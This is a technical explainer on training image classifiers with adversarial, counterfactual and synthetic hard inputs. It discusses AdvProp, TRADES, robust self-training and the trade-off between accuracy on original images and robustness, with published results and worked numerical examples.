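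Batch normalization keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range. A network computes many features for each image, such as how strongly it responds to a certain texture. For each feature, a normalization layer takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch and replaces each value a with

γ · (a − μ) ÷ σ + β

where γ and β are learned weights. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) At test time there may be no batch, so the layer uses running averages of μ and σ from training.

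Batch normalization works well if the images in a batch are similar. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 on ordinary images and 2 on images with adversarial pixel changes, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. An ordinary image with a value of 1 is one standard deviation above its group's mean, but normalizing with the batch's statistics gives it a value of 0, as if it were average. The running averages come from the same mixture, so they are wrong for a test set that contains only ordinary images.

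AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalization layers and shares all the other weights. One training step is:

1. Take a batch of ordinary images.
2. Use PGD, with the auxiliary normalization layers switched on, to make an adversarial copy of each image.
3. Compute the loss on the ordinary images with the main normalization layers.
4. Compute the loss on the adversarial copies with the auxiliary layers.
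5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

The objective is therefore the average of L(x, y) + max L(x + δ, y), where δ is a pixel change within the budget. Madry and colleagues' earlier form of adversarial training contains only the max term. At test time, the developer removes the auxiliary layers, so the finished classifier is no larger than an ordinary one. Training is much slower because, with five PGD steps per image, it takes about seven times as many passes through the network as ordinary training.

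Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of classifiers that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. They used PGD with budgets of 1 to 4 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255. The results for B7 were:

| Test set | Ordinary training | AdvProp | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.5% | 85.2% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-C (blur, noise, weather and similar corruptions), error score | 59.4 | 52.9 | 6.5 |
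| ImageNet-A (difficult real photographs) | 37.7% | 44.7% | 7.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs with their textures replaced) | 21.8% | 26.6% | 4.8 |

The ImageNet-C score is a scaled error rate, so lower is better, and its fall of 6.5 is not a rise of 6.5 percentage points in accuracy. The other three rows give accuracy. The paper's introduction gives slightly different improvements for three of the test sets, including 9.0 for ImageNet-C, but its detailed results support the figures here.

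The 0.7-point gain on ImageNet means the network classified 350 more of the 50,000 photographs correctly. That was enough to set a record in 2019, which later models have long since beaten. The larger gains on the other test sets are more surprising, since the network had not trained on corrupted or stylized pictures.

### Normalization, model size and attack strength

To measure the effect of separate normalization, Xie and colleagues also trained networks on the same mixture of ordinary and adversarial images using a single set of normalization layers. The table gives original accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4.

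| Network | Ordinary images only | Mixture, shared normalization | Mixture, separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

For the two ResNets, separate normalization turned a loss in accuracy into a gain. EfficientNet-B7, however, gained 0.6 points even with shared normalization, and separate layers added only 0.1. Mixed statistics therefore can't fully explain why earlier attempts failed. Xie and colleagues also point to the earlier studies' less capable networks and their budget of 16 instead of 4. Network size alone doesn't prevent the loss, because the large ResNet-200 still lost accuracy with shared normalization.

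In a network the size of B7, the separate layers added little accuracy on the original images but helped more on unusual ones. On ImageNet-A, accuracy was 37.7% with ordinary training, 40.4% with shared normalization and 44.7% with separate normalization.

AdvProp's benefit grew with the size of the network. With the best budget for each network, the gain in original accuracy was at most 0.4 points for EfficientNets smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 for those larger than B4. Small networks did better with weaker attacks. B0's accuracy was 77.6% with a budget of 1, but 77.1% with a budget of 4, slightly lower than with ordinary training. B7's accuracy was 85.0% with a budget of 1 and 85.2% with a budget of 4. Raising the budget to 6 increased B7's accuracy to 85.3%, but reduced its accuracy with shared normalization to 85.0%. Chance could account for some of the differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points.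 Xie and colleagues chose the best budgets using the same photographs on which they reported accuracy, which slightly favors AdvProp.

AdvProp also improved B7 without AutoAugment. B7 reached 84.0% accuracy with basic augmentation. Adding AutoAugment raised that by 0.5 points, adding AdvProp raised it by 0.9, and adding both raised it by 1.2. The gains overlap, but the network seems to learn something from adversarial images that it does not learn from rotations and color changes.

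These comparisons don't include a network trained on two ordinary versions of each image, so they don't show how much of AdvProp's 0.7 points came from the adversarial changes. AdvProp trains on two versions of each image at every step, while the ordinary network trains on one. *Adversarial AutoAugment* shows that extra versions with standard augmentation, together with a new schedule, can add a point by themselves.

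### Vision transformers

AdvProp's separate layers solve a problem that many newer classifiers don't have. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and normally use layer normalization, which takes the mean and standard deviation over the features of a single patch. An adversarial image in the batch therefore can't change how the network normalizes an ordinary one.

Training on adversarial images can raise an image classifier's accuracy on unmodified images. Herrmann and colleagues' Pyramid Adversarial Training (2022) alters images at several scales at once, from large blocks of pixels to single pixels. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports that this method raised a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 72.90% to 73.52%.

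The same paper proposes a cheaper version that keeps one adversarial pattern for the whole training set instead of computing a new one for every image. The pattern is a weighted sum of patterns at different scales:

δ = Σₛ mₛ · δₛ

where δₛ is the pattern at scale s, limited to the budget, and mₛ is its weight. As in AdvProp, the loss has one part for ordinary images and another for altered ones. Computing how to change the network's weights also gives the gradient for the pattern at almost no extra cost, so the program updates both together. The pattern therefore changes along with the network, and it doesn't go stale as a stored batch does.

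Using a shared pattern raised accuracy by 1.97 points to 74.87% and reduced training time from 36.5 to 26.6 hours. A shared pattern is unlikely to be the worst change for any one image, so the result suggests that accuracy on the original images can improve without finding each image's worst change precisely. The two methods also had different limits on the size of the change (8/255 for the shared pattern and 6/255 for the individual ones), which may explain part of the difference.

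The gain depended heavily on the other augmentation used. With a different augmentation setting, the transformer reached 79.84% accuracy without the shared pattern, which added only 0.31 to 0.44 points.

### Images made against a misleading cue

Some errors occur because a classifier relies on the wrong feature. If most blond people in the training photographs are women, a network may learn to predict hair color partly from the face. Small pixel changes or rotations don't break this association. A generator can instead produce a counterfactual image, a version of a photograph changed just enough to alter the classifier's prediction.

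Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use such images to correct the classifier. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Their method works in rounds:

1. Pick a training image and a label other than its own.
2. Use a diffusion model to change the image until the classifier gives it the new label.
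3. Show the original and the changed image to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the changed image to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier after going through the dataset, and repeat.

For example, the generator may change an image of a blond woman into one of a blond man, which the classifier then labels "not blond". The teacher still classifies the hair as blond, so the image enters the training data, where blond men were rare, with the label "blond". The teacher's check also addresses the problem of wrong labels, because an image that has changed class doesn't keep its old label.

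The method generates hard inputs once per round instead of at every weight update, so it falls between one-off retraining and full adversarial augmentation. It works only if the generator changes the misleading cue. On a test with gray squares, the researchers' preferred generator raised the score from 51.1% to 94.5%, while two older generators left it unchanged.

These scores are average group accuracy. The researchers divided the test images into four groups by class and by whether the misleading cue was present, then averaged the four accuracies. On four of the datasets, they used 1,000 training images in which the cue and class were strongly linked. They compared their method with random changes made by a diffusion model.

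| Task | Before | Random diffusion changes | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray squares | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces with an added copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicles in rats | 65.9% | 65.9% | 83.9% |

Random changes had no effect on three of the five tasks, so targeting the changes at the classifier's weakness made a large difference. The teacher's knowledge was just as important. When the teacher answered at random in the gray-square test, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. In most experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the misleading link, and a developer with a biased dataset may not have such data. A human teacher also improved the classifier on the gray squares, though only in a test with a weaker link between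 cue and class.

The gains were smaller for a network that started from UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images. On the cancer task, counterfactual images raised its score from 67.9% to 70.6% when the researchers retrained the whole model, and from 70.6% to 75.2% when they trained only a final layer.

A large gain in average group accuracy doesn't imply a large gain in original accuracy. In the follicle dataset, the cell layers define the class, but growing follicles are usually big and early-stage ones are usually small. A classifier that looked only at size would be right on 1,235 of the 1,507 images, or 82%, but its average group accuracy would be 50%. A classifier with 83.9% accuracy in every group would raise the group average by almost 34 points and original accuracy by about 2. If the original test images contain the same misleading link between size and class as the training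 data, correcting the classifier could lower original accuracy, because it would no longer benefit from the shortcut.

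## Why accuracy on original images rises or falls

Training on hard inputs has raised accuracy on original images in some experiments and lowered it in others, even where the labels were correct. Adversarial training, which uses small worst-case pixel changes, lowers it most consistently. Researchers disagree about whether these losses are unavoidable or come from too little data and imperfect training methods.

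### The cost in published models

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's accuracy on original images and its accuracy under attack, meaning on images altered to defeat that network. Many omit the same network's accuracy after ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much adversarial training lowered its accuracy on original images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated this difference for models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist pixel changes. Bunzel found a published accuracy for what the benchmark counts as the same architecture with ordinary training for 90 of the leaderboard's 186 models.

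| Dataset and perturbation budget | Models | Average difference in original accuracy (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 41 | −7.92 | −15.76 to −2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total | 9 | −4.04 | −6.95 to −0.84 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 10 | −13.96 | −21.52 to −6.90 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | −8.52 | −20.51 to +0.39 |

The "total" budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes. A total of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, lets each value change by only about 2.3/255, which may be why this budget reduced accuracy the least.

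Bunzel took the accuracies on original images from papers and model collections instead of retraining the networks, so differences in training methods affect the results. Some of these differences make the loss of accuracy look too small. About a quarter of the leaderboard's CIFAR models with the per-pixel budget were trained on extra data, and the ImageNet baselines come from older training recipes that developers have since improved.

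Only one of the 90 models was more accurate on original images than its baseline, by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Bunzel doesn't explain this gain. A better training recipe could account for it, and so could a change in architecture, because the "exact" ImageNet matches include networks with redesigned first layers. The gain is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training can raise accuracy.

The paper's most striking gaps, which average 7.7 to 29.5 points, are between adversarially trained models and the best ordinary classifier of any design. Much of that difference comes from network design.

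In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained both versions of each network themselves, which makes the comparison cleaner. With a budget of 8/255, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-18's original accuracy from 95.09% to 84.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.42% to 55.62% on CIFAR-100. The larger WideResNet-28-10 lost 9.0 and 18.1 points, respectively. These losses exceed Bunzel's averages, probably because the leaderboard includes more advanced methods and models with extra data.

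These networks were all trained to resist attacks, so their drops in accuracy don't show what happens when a developer adds a few hundred misclassified images to a training set. AdvProp, which also trains on ordinary images and uses smaller pixel changes, raised accuracy on the original ImageNet images.

### How a correctly labeled input can increase error

Extra data can make a model worse even when the labels are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen in a model simple enough to work out by hand. The example below uses the paper's setup with invented values.

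The model predicts a number from three inputs by computing a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃. The correct coefficients are a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. Its only training example is (0, 0, 1), with an output of 1, which determines c but gives no information about a or b. Training finds the model that fits this example perfectly with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. That model has a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so only a is wrong.

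An engineer then finds a hard input, (1, 1, 0). The correct output is 1 but the model predicts 0, so the squared error is 1. After the engineer adds this example to the training data, a and b must add up to 1, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The error on the hard input falls to 0. However, a is only half its correct value, and b, which was correct before, is now wrong.

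The effect on original inputs depends on how much x₁ and x₂ vary among them. If the two vary independently around zero, with variances v₁ and v₂, the average squared error is

v₁(a − 1)² + v₂b²

| Variances of x₁ and x₂ | Original error before | Original error after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 10 and 1 | 10 | 2.75 |

The same correct example can raise or lower the error, depending on the variances v₁ and v₂. Here, the error rises when v₂ is more than three times v₁, because the new mistake in b then adds more error than the improvement in a removes. If the variances are equal, the error halves.

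Adding another example can remove this error. If the engineer also adds (1, −1, 0), whose correct output is 1, the model must satisfy both a + b = 1 and a − b = 1. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which makes the error zero whatever the variances are.

Raghunathan and colleagues also illustrate the problem with a curve-fitting example. The true function is a staircase, and a straight line through a few training points follows its overall rise well. Adding slightly shifted copies of those points forces the fitted curve to be flat near each one, as the staircase is. The smoothest curve through all the points bends to do this, which causes large errors farther away, where there are few training points.

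Training a deep network doesn't simply find the smallest coefficients, so these examples are no guide to how much accuracy an image classifier will lose. But they show that accuracy can fall even when every label is correct and a single classifier could be right on both original and altered inputs.

### Features that an attack can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a conflict can exist, and that when it does, no training method can avoid the loss. Their example, as described in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), has one feature that usually matches the label and many others that are each only weakly related to it.

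Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak features has an average of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can move the average of the weak features from 0.3 to −0.3. A classifier that relies on them is then right only 0.1% of the time. The attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Resisting the attack therefore lowers accuracy on original inputs from 99.9% to 95%, and more data wouldn't prevent the drop.

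Yang and colleagues tested whether real images are close enough together for this conflict to arise. They measured the distance between images with different labels as the largest difference in any one pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
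| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

After Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, every distance between images of different classes is more than twice the budget, the largest alteration allowed. An altered image is therefore always closer to its original than to any image of another class. A classifier that could compare an image with every possible image in each class, and choose the class with the closest one, would be right on all original images and all permitted alterations. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy on original images and accuracy on altered ones is not intrinsic to these tasks.

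This is good evidence against the conflict at the usual budgets. But a real classifier has only a sample of each class, and a new photograph may be far from every training image, including those of its own class. A single differing pixel is also enough to make the distance large. The result therefore shows that a robust and accurate classifier could exist, but it doesn't show how to find one.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks for which perfectly robust classifiers always exist, but no learning algorithm reliably finds one. A simple algorithm always finds a classifier with 100% accuracy on original inputs. Under attack, however, the classifiers produced by any learning algorithm have less than 51% accuracy when averaged over the family.

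In these tasks, one fragile feature always determines the label, but a small change can destroy that feature. The sturdy features also determine the label, through a rule that differs from task to task and has no pattern to learn. Thirty sturdy features that can each be +1 or −1 have over a billion combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover very few of them. Photographs surely have more regular patterns than these tasks do. People easily recognize slightly altered photographs, as both this paper and Raghunathan and colleagues point out, so an accurate and robust rule must exist for photographs.

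### Too few training images

Even if a robust and accurate rule exists, a classifier might not learn it because it has too little training data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that adversarial training lowered accuracy on original CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The network was large enough to fit the training images, since it classified 100% of them correctly both with and without an attack. But a network can memorize its training images even if the useful features conflict, so this result doesn't rule out the account of Tsipras and colleagues.

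Raghunathan and colleagues found more direct evidence by training networks on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images. The drop in accuracy on original images shrank as the training set grew, whereas an unavoidable conflict would leave a drop however many images they used. The prediction that the drop would eventually disappear is an extrapolation beyond their largest training set.

The larger losses on CIFAR-100 also fit this explanation. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, which leaves 500 images per class instead of 5,000. But telling 100 classes apart is harder, and that alone could increase the loss.

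*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) seems to contradict the data explanation. It finds that a trade-off remains in linear regression regardless of the learning algorithm, computing power or amount of data. To see how this can happen, suppose the correct output equals the input, and an attacker can shift the input by 0.5 without changing the correct output.

If every input is 0.1 or −0.1, a model that returns its input has no error on original inputs and a squared error of 0.25 under attack. A model that always returns 0 has a squared error of 0.01 in both cases, so it resists the attack better but does slightly worse on original inputs. More data does not remove this tradeoff.

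If the inputs are 1 and −1 instead, returning the input gives the lowest error of any linear rule, with or without the attack. The trade-off disappears because the inputs are too far apart for the attack to close the gap between them.

Raghunathan and colleagues assume that the correct model is also right on every altered input, as people are when they look at slightly altered photographs. In the example with small inputs, however, the correct model fails under attack. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that the usual image datasets are closer to the first situation, in which more data helps.

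### Imperfect training methods

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on original images to current training methods. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network classified 100% of the training images and 93.81% of the test images correctly, while their adversarially trained network scored 99.84% and 83.51%. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 6 percentage points for the ordinary network and 16 for the adversarially trained one.

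They tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each training step so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. On images of house numbers, dropout raised the original accuracy of a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Dropout also improved the ordinary network, so the difference in original accuracy between the two fell only from 4.0 points to 2.6.

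The same remedy helped much less on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.3 points to 7.4. So part of the drop comes from training choices that can be corrected, but these experiments don't show that better methods could remove all of it. They also don't separate the effect of the methods from the effect of too little data, because dropout helps mainly when a network would otherwise overfit its training set.

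Whether accuracy rises or falls can also depend on network size. On handwritten digits, the strongest version of TRADES lowered a small network's accuracy on original images from 99.20% to 97.54%. With the same settings, a larger network's accuracy rose slightly, from 99.51% to 99.59%. As with AdvProp, the larger network could learn to handle altered images without losing accuracy on original ones.

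### Changes that natural images would not show

Most combinations of pixel values look like random noise. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all combinations, and researchers call this part the image manifold. Rotating a photograph or moving slightly through an image generator's latent space usually produces another natural-looking image, whereas adding a pixel pattern chosen to cause the most classifier error usually doesn't.

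*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the effect on original accuracy depends on whether the synthetic inputs lie on the data manifold. It reports that ordinary adversarial attacks produce inputs off the manifold, but that a search can also find hard inputs on it. Resistance to these on-manifold inputs was clearly related to accuracy on new images, and training on them raised that accuracy.

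The linear example suggests that errors matter most in the directions in which original inputs vary. Hard inputs on the manifold lie in those directions, so a model that fails on them could make the same mistake on an ordinary photograph.

Other experiments support this explanation only in part. Raghunathan and colleagues found that training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts raised accuracy on original CIFAR-10 images from 94.6% to 95.0%. But Engstrom and colleagues found that the same kind of training slightly lowered original accuracy with a smaller network. Training on random rotations lowered it much more for their ImageNet network, although rotated photographs still look natural.

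By contrast, AdvProp raised accuracy even though its pixel changes probably move images off the manifold of natural images. Staying close to natural images is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain, but it may make one more likely if the images still match their labels.

### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019, computes the loss on the ordinary image instead of the altered one and adds a penalty. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe this penalty as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's outputs for ordinary and adversarial images. For one image, the training objective is

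L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels, and x′ is an altered version of x within the budget. The divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all labels, and it is zero if p and q are identical. The search looks for the alteration that changes the probabilities most, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a network with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the ordinary image and 0.6 on the altered one. Its loss is 0.11 and its divergence is 0.23. Another network gives the correct label 0.7 on both images, so its loss is 0.36 and its divergence is zero. With β = 1, the first network has the lower total, 0.33 compared with 0.36. With β = 6, the first network's total rises to 1.46, so training favors the second, which is less confident but more consistent. On images that are harder to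 classify, this lower confidence can lead to errors.

Yang and colleagues tested TRADES with two values of β on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. Ordinary training gave 93.47% accuracy on original images and 7.89% under attack. TRADES gave 92.27% and 79.90% with β = 1, and 88.92% and 82.13% with β = 6. Raising β from 1 to 6 thus lowered accuracy on original images by over 3 points and raised accuracy under attack by about 2.

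Lowering the weight too far removes most of the protection. In Hou and Liu's experiments on CIFAR-10, cutting it from 2 to 0.2 raised accuracy on original images from 81.92% to 91.49%, but accuracy under attack fell from 41.50% to 3.31%.

TRADES doesn't reliably preserve more accuracy on original images than plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured 85.55% for TRADES with β = 3 and 83.51% for plain adversarial training, while Raghunathan and colleagues measured 84.0% for TRADES and 87.3% for plain adversarial training. In both studies, TRADES was more accurate under attack. TRADES lets developers choose the balance between accuracy on original images and accuracy under attack, but it doesn't remove the cause of the trade-off.

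### More images, with or without labels

If lack of data causes the loss, extra images should reduce it. Labels are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues used a method called robust self-training:

1. Train a network on the labeled images in the ordinary way.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabeled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both collections.

They added 500,000 unlabeled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labeled ones and tested all the networks with a budget of 8/255.

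| Training | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with the extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on original images by 4.5 points, to 91.8%, and its accuracy under attack by 12.7 points. They also helped the ordinary network, which reached 96.4% on original images. The accuracy lost to adversarial training therefore fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. This is a large improvement, but more than half of the loss remained even with eleven times as many images.

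In the linear example, unlabeled inputs show how much x₁ and x₂ vary, but not what the correct coefficients are. Robust self-training can then choose, among models that satisfy a + b = 1, the one whose predictions on original inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. Since the ordinary model has a = b = 0, this means minimizing v₁a² + v₂b².

With variances of 1 and 10, the solution is a = 10/11 and b = 1/11. The error on original inputs is about 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 2.75 after simply adding the hard input. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, this method never does worse than the ordinary model.

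But the method can do worse than just adding the hard input. With variances of 10 and 1, it chooses a = 1/11 and b = 10/11, which gives an error of 9.09, compared with 10 for the ordinary model and 2.75 for adding the hard input. Staying close to the old predictions protects against harm, but it can lose most of the benefit when the old model was badly wrong.

Raghunathan and colleagues looked for this drawback in their experiments with rotations and shifts, where training on hard images had already raised accuracy on original images from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. They don't report results there for an ordinary network trained with the extra images, so the additional gain may come from those images alone.

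A generator could also supply extra images, labeled with the requested class. VanillaBench includes classifiers trained on images from diffusion models, but it doesn't measure the effect of those images separately. Generated images would help only if they matched their labels and showed variations missing from the original training set.

### Gentler treatment of images near a boundary

Some images are so close to the boundary between two classes that a tiny change makes the network misclassify them. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much these images contribute to adversarial training. They picked out CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly but could be made to misclassify with a change of at most 0.8/255.

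Training normally allowed changes of up to 8/255. Cutting this limit to 0.8/255 for only the boundary images hardly changed accuracy under attack and improved accuracy on original images. Cutting it for the other images instead greatly reduced accuracy under attack. The largest changes to boundary images therefore seem to complicate the classifier's decisions without making it more robust.

Their training method, RAAT, uses smaller changes for boundary images and adds a consistency rule. It makes two augmented copies of each photograph, u and v, and then an adversarial version of each, u′ and v′. It blends the two adversarial versions and trains the network so that

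f(λu′ + (1 − λ)v′) ≈ λf(u) + (1 − λ)f(v)

where f gives the network's predictions and λ sets the proportions of the blend. The aim is for the predictions to change gradually as the image changes, instead of staying fixed and then jumping at a boundary.

The table compares original accuracy after plain adversarial training and after RAAT, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
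|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 87.49% → 87.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% → 58.53% | 59.95% → 59.89% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 46.32% → 46.77% | 47.79% → 49.32% |

RAAT also raised accuracy under the strongest attack in all six cases, for example from 46.74% to 47.94% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. So the gains in original accuracy didn't come from giving up robustness. But two of the six differences in original accuracy are well within the variation between runs.

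The main comparisons don't include ordinary training, so it is hard to judge how large the gains are relative to the accuracy lost. Hou and Liu's ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reached 95.09% accuracy on original CIFAR-10 images. If Wang and colleagues' network would have reached about the same accuracy with ordinary training, RAAT recovered only around 6% of the lost accuracy.

### Changing fewer weights

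Another way to limit the loss of accuracy on original images is to protect what the network has already learned. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) starts with a pretrained network, measures which weights the adversarial loss would change most, and trains only the top 5%. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, these weights accounted for 67.7% of the total size of the gradients.

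The method gave 3.04 points higher accuracy on original images than LoRA did. LoRA is a common way of adapting large models by training a small number of added weights. The comparison is between two efficient forms of adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the network lost compared with ordinary training.

The selected weights also affect accuracy on original images. Setting them to zero in an adversarially trained network cut its accuracy under attack from 43.60% to 3.70% and its original accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Setting a random 5% of weights to zero cut original accuracy only to 81.83%. Training can therefore still lower accuracy on original images even if it changes only the selected 5% of weights.

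### A larger share of ordinary images

The simplest remedy is to include more unaltered images in training. Hou and Liu varied the share of unaltered images and split the rest equally among altered images with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The table gives the results for ResNet-18.

| Share of ordinary images | CIFAR-10, original accuracy | CIFAR-10, under attack (8/255) | CIFAR-100, original accuracy |
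|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.08% | 43.45% | 64.49% |
| 33% | 92.77% | 44.85% | 66.22% |
| 43% | 93.85% | 45.16% | 67.97% |
| 50% | 93.62% | 44.23% | 68.68% |
| 100% (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 0.00% | 75.42% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the share from 20% to 43% improved accuracy both on original images and under attack, so original accuracy can rise without a loss of robustness. The larger WideResNet-28-10 showed a trade-off, however. Raising the share from 20% to 50% increased its original accuracy from 94.19% to 94.91% but reduced its accuracy under attack from 48.27% to 43.71%. Even at 50%, all the networks were less accurate on original images than they were with ordinary training.

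These results also depend on information that a deployed classifier wouldn't normally have. Hou and Liu's network receives the perturbation budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal features accordingly, much as AdvProp uses separate normalization layers for ordinary and adversarial images. For testing, the researchers set the budget to zero for original images and 8/255 for the strongest attack.

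When the network was given a budget of 8/255 for every image, its accuracy under attack stayed at 45.16%, but its accuracy on original images fell from 93.85% to 87.44%. A plain ResNet-18 trained on a mixture of budgets, without the budget as an input, scored 87.59% on original images and 39.21% under attack. The high original accuracy in the table therefore depends mostly on telling the network that an image is unaltered. A developer who can't know whether an image has been altered should expect a much smaller benefit in original accuracy.

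## How hard the inputs should be

Adding ordinary images makes training on hard inputs gentler, and so does making the inputs less hard. A search for the lowest possible accuracy favors images on which the classifier fails badly, but these may not be the best training data. For example, the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained with AdvProp did better with weak pixel changes than with strong ones.

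### Measures of difficulty

An image that is hard by one measure may be easy by another. The table shows four invented pictures of cats and the probabilities that a classifier gives to "cat", "dog" and "fox".

| Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Correct? | Loss | Entropy | Gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Yes | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.05 |
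| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | No | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | No | 4.61 | 0.11 | 0.97 |

Entropy measures how unsure the classifier is:

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of label i. It is zero when one label has all the probability, and with three labels it is highest, at 1.10, when they are equally likely. The last column is a rough guide to an image's distance from the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes from one label to another.

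The second picture has a higher loss than the third, even though the classifier gets the second one right. The measures differ most on the fourth picture, which has by far the highest loss but the same entropy as the easiest one. Entropy doesn't depend on the picture's label, so it can't distinguish a confident error from a confident correct answer.

Whether a search looks for high loss or high entropy affects which invalid images it collects. If the fourth picture really shows a dog, its label is wrong, and a search for high loss would pick it first. A search for high entropy would pass over it but might find pictures that look half like a cat and half like a dog.

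### Deliberate Practice

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, used entropy to generate images for classifiers that trained on no real photographs. Their method, Deliberate Practice, works as follows:

1. Generate an initial set of images with a text-to-image diffusion model, using the class names as prompts.
2. Train the classifier on these images and regularly check its accuracy on real validation photographs.
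3. When several checks in a row show no improvement, generate a batch of images that the current classifier is unsure about.
4. Add the batch to the existing images and continue training.
5. Near the end, stop adding images and gradually reduce the size of the weight updates.

The number of checks in step 3 increases as the training set grows. When the number was fixed, the program kept requesting new images before the classifier had been trained on all the existing ones.

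To produce uncertain images, the program changes the denoising process. At each step, the diffusion model moves a noisy picture xₜ in a direction that makes it more probable for the requested label y. The program also estimates what the finished picture will look like, written x̂₀, and gives this estimate to the classifier f. It then works out how to change the noisy picture to raise the classifier's entropy, and adds the two directions:

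∇ log p(xₜ | y) + ω · ∇H(f(x̂₀))

The number ω sets the strength of the guidance. At ω = 0, the diffusion model works as usual. The estimated pictures are blurry but show enough color and shape for the classifier to respond to.

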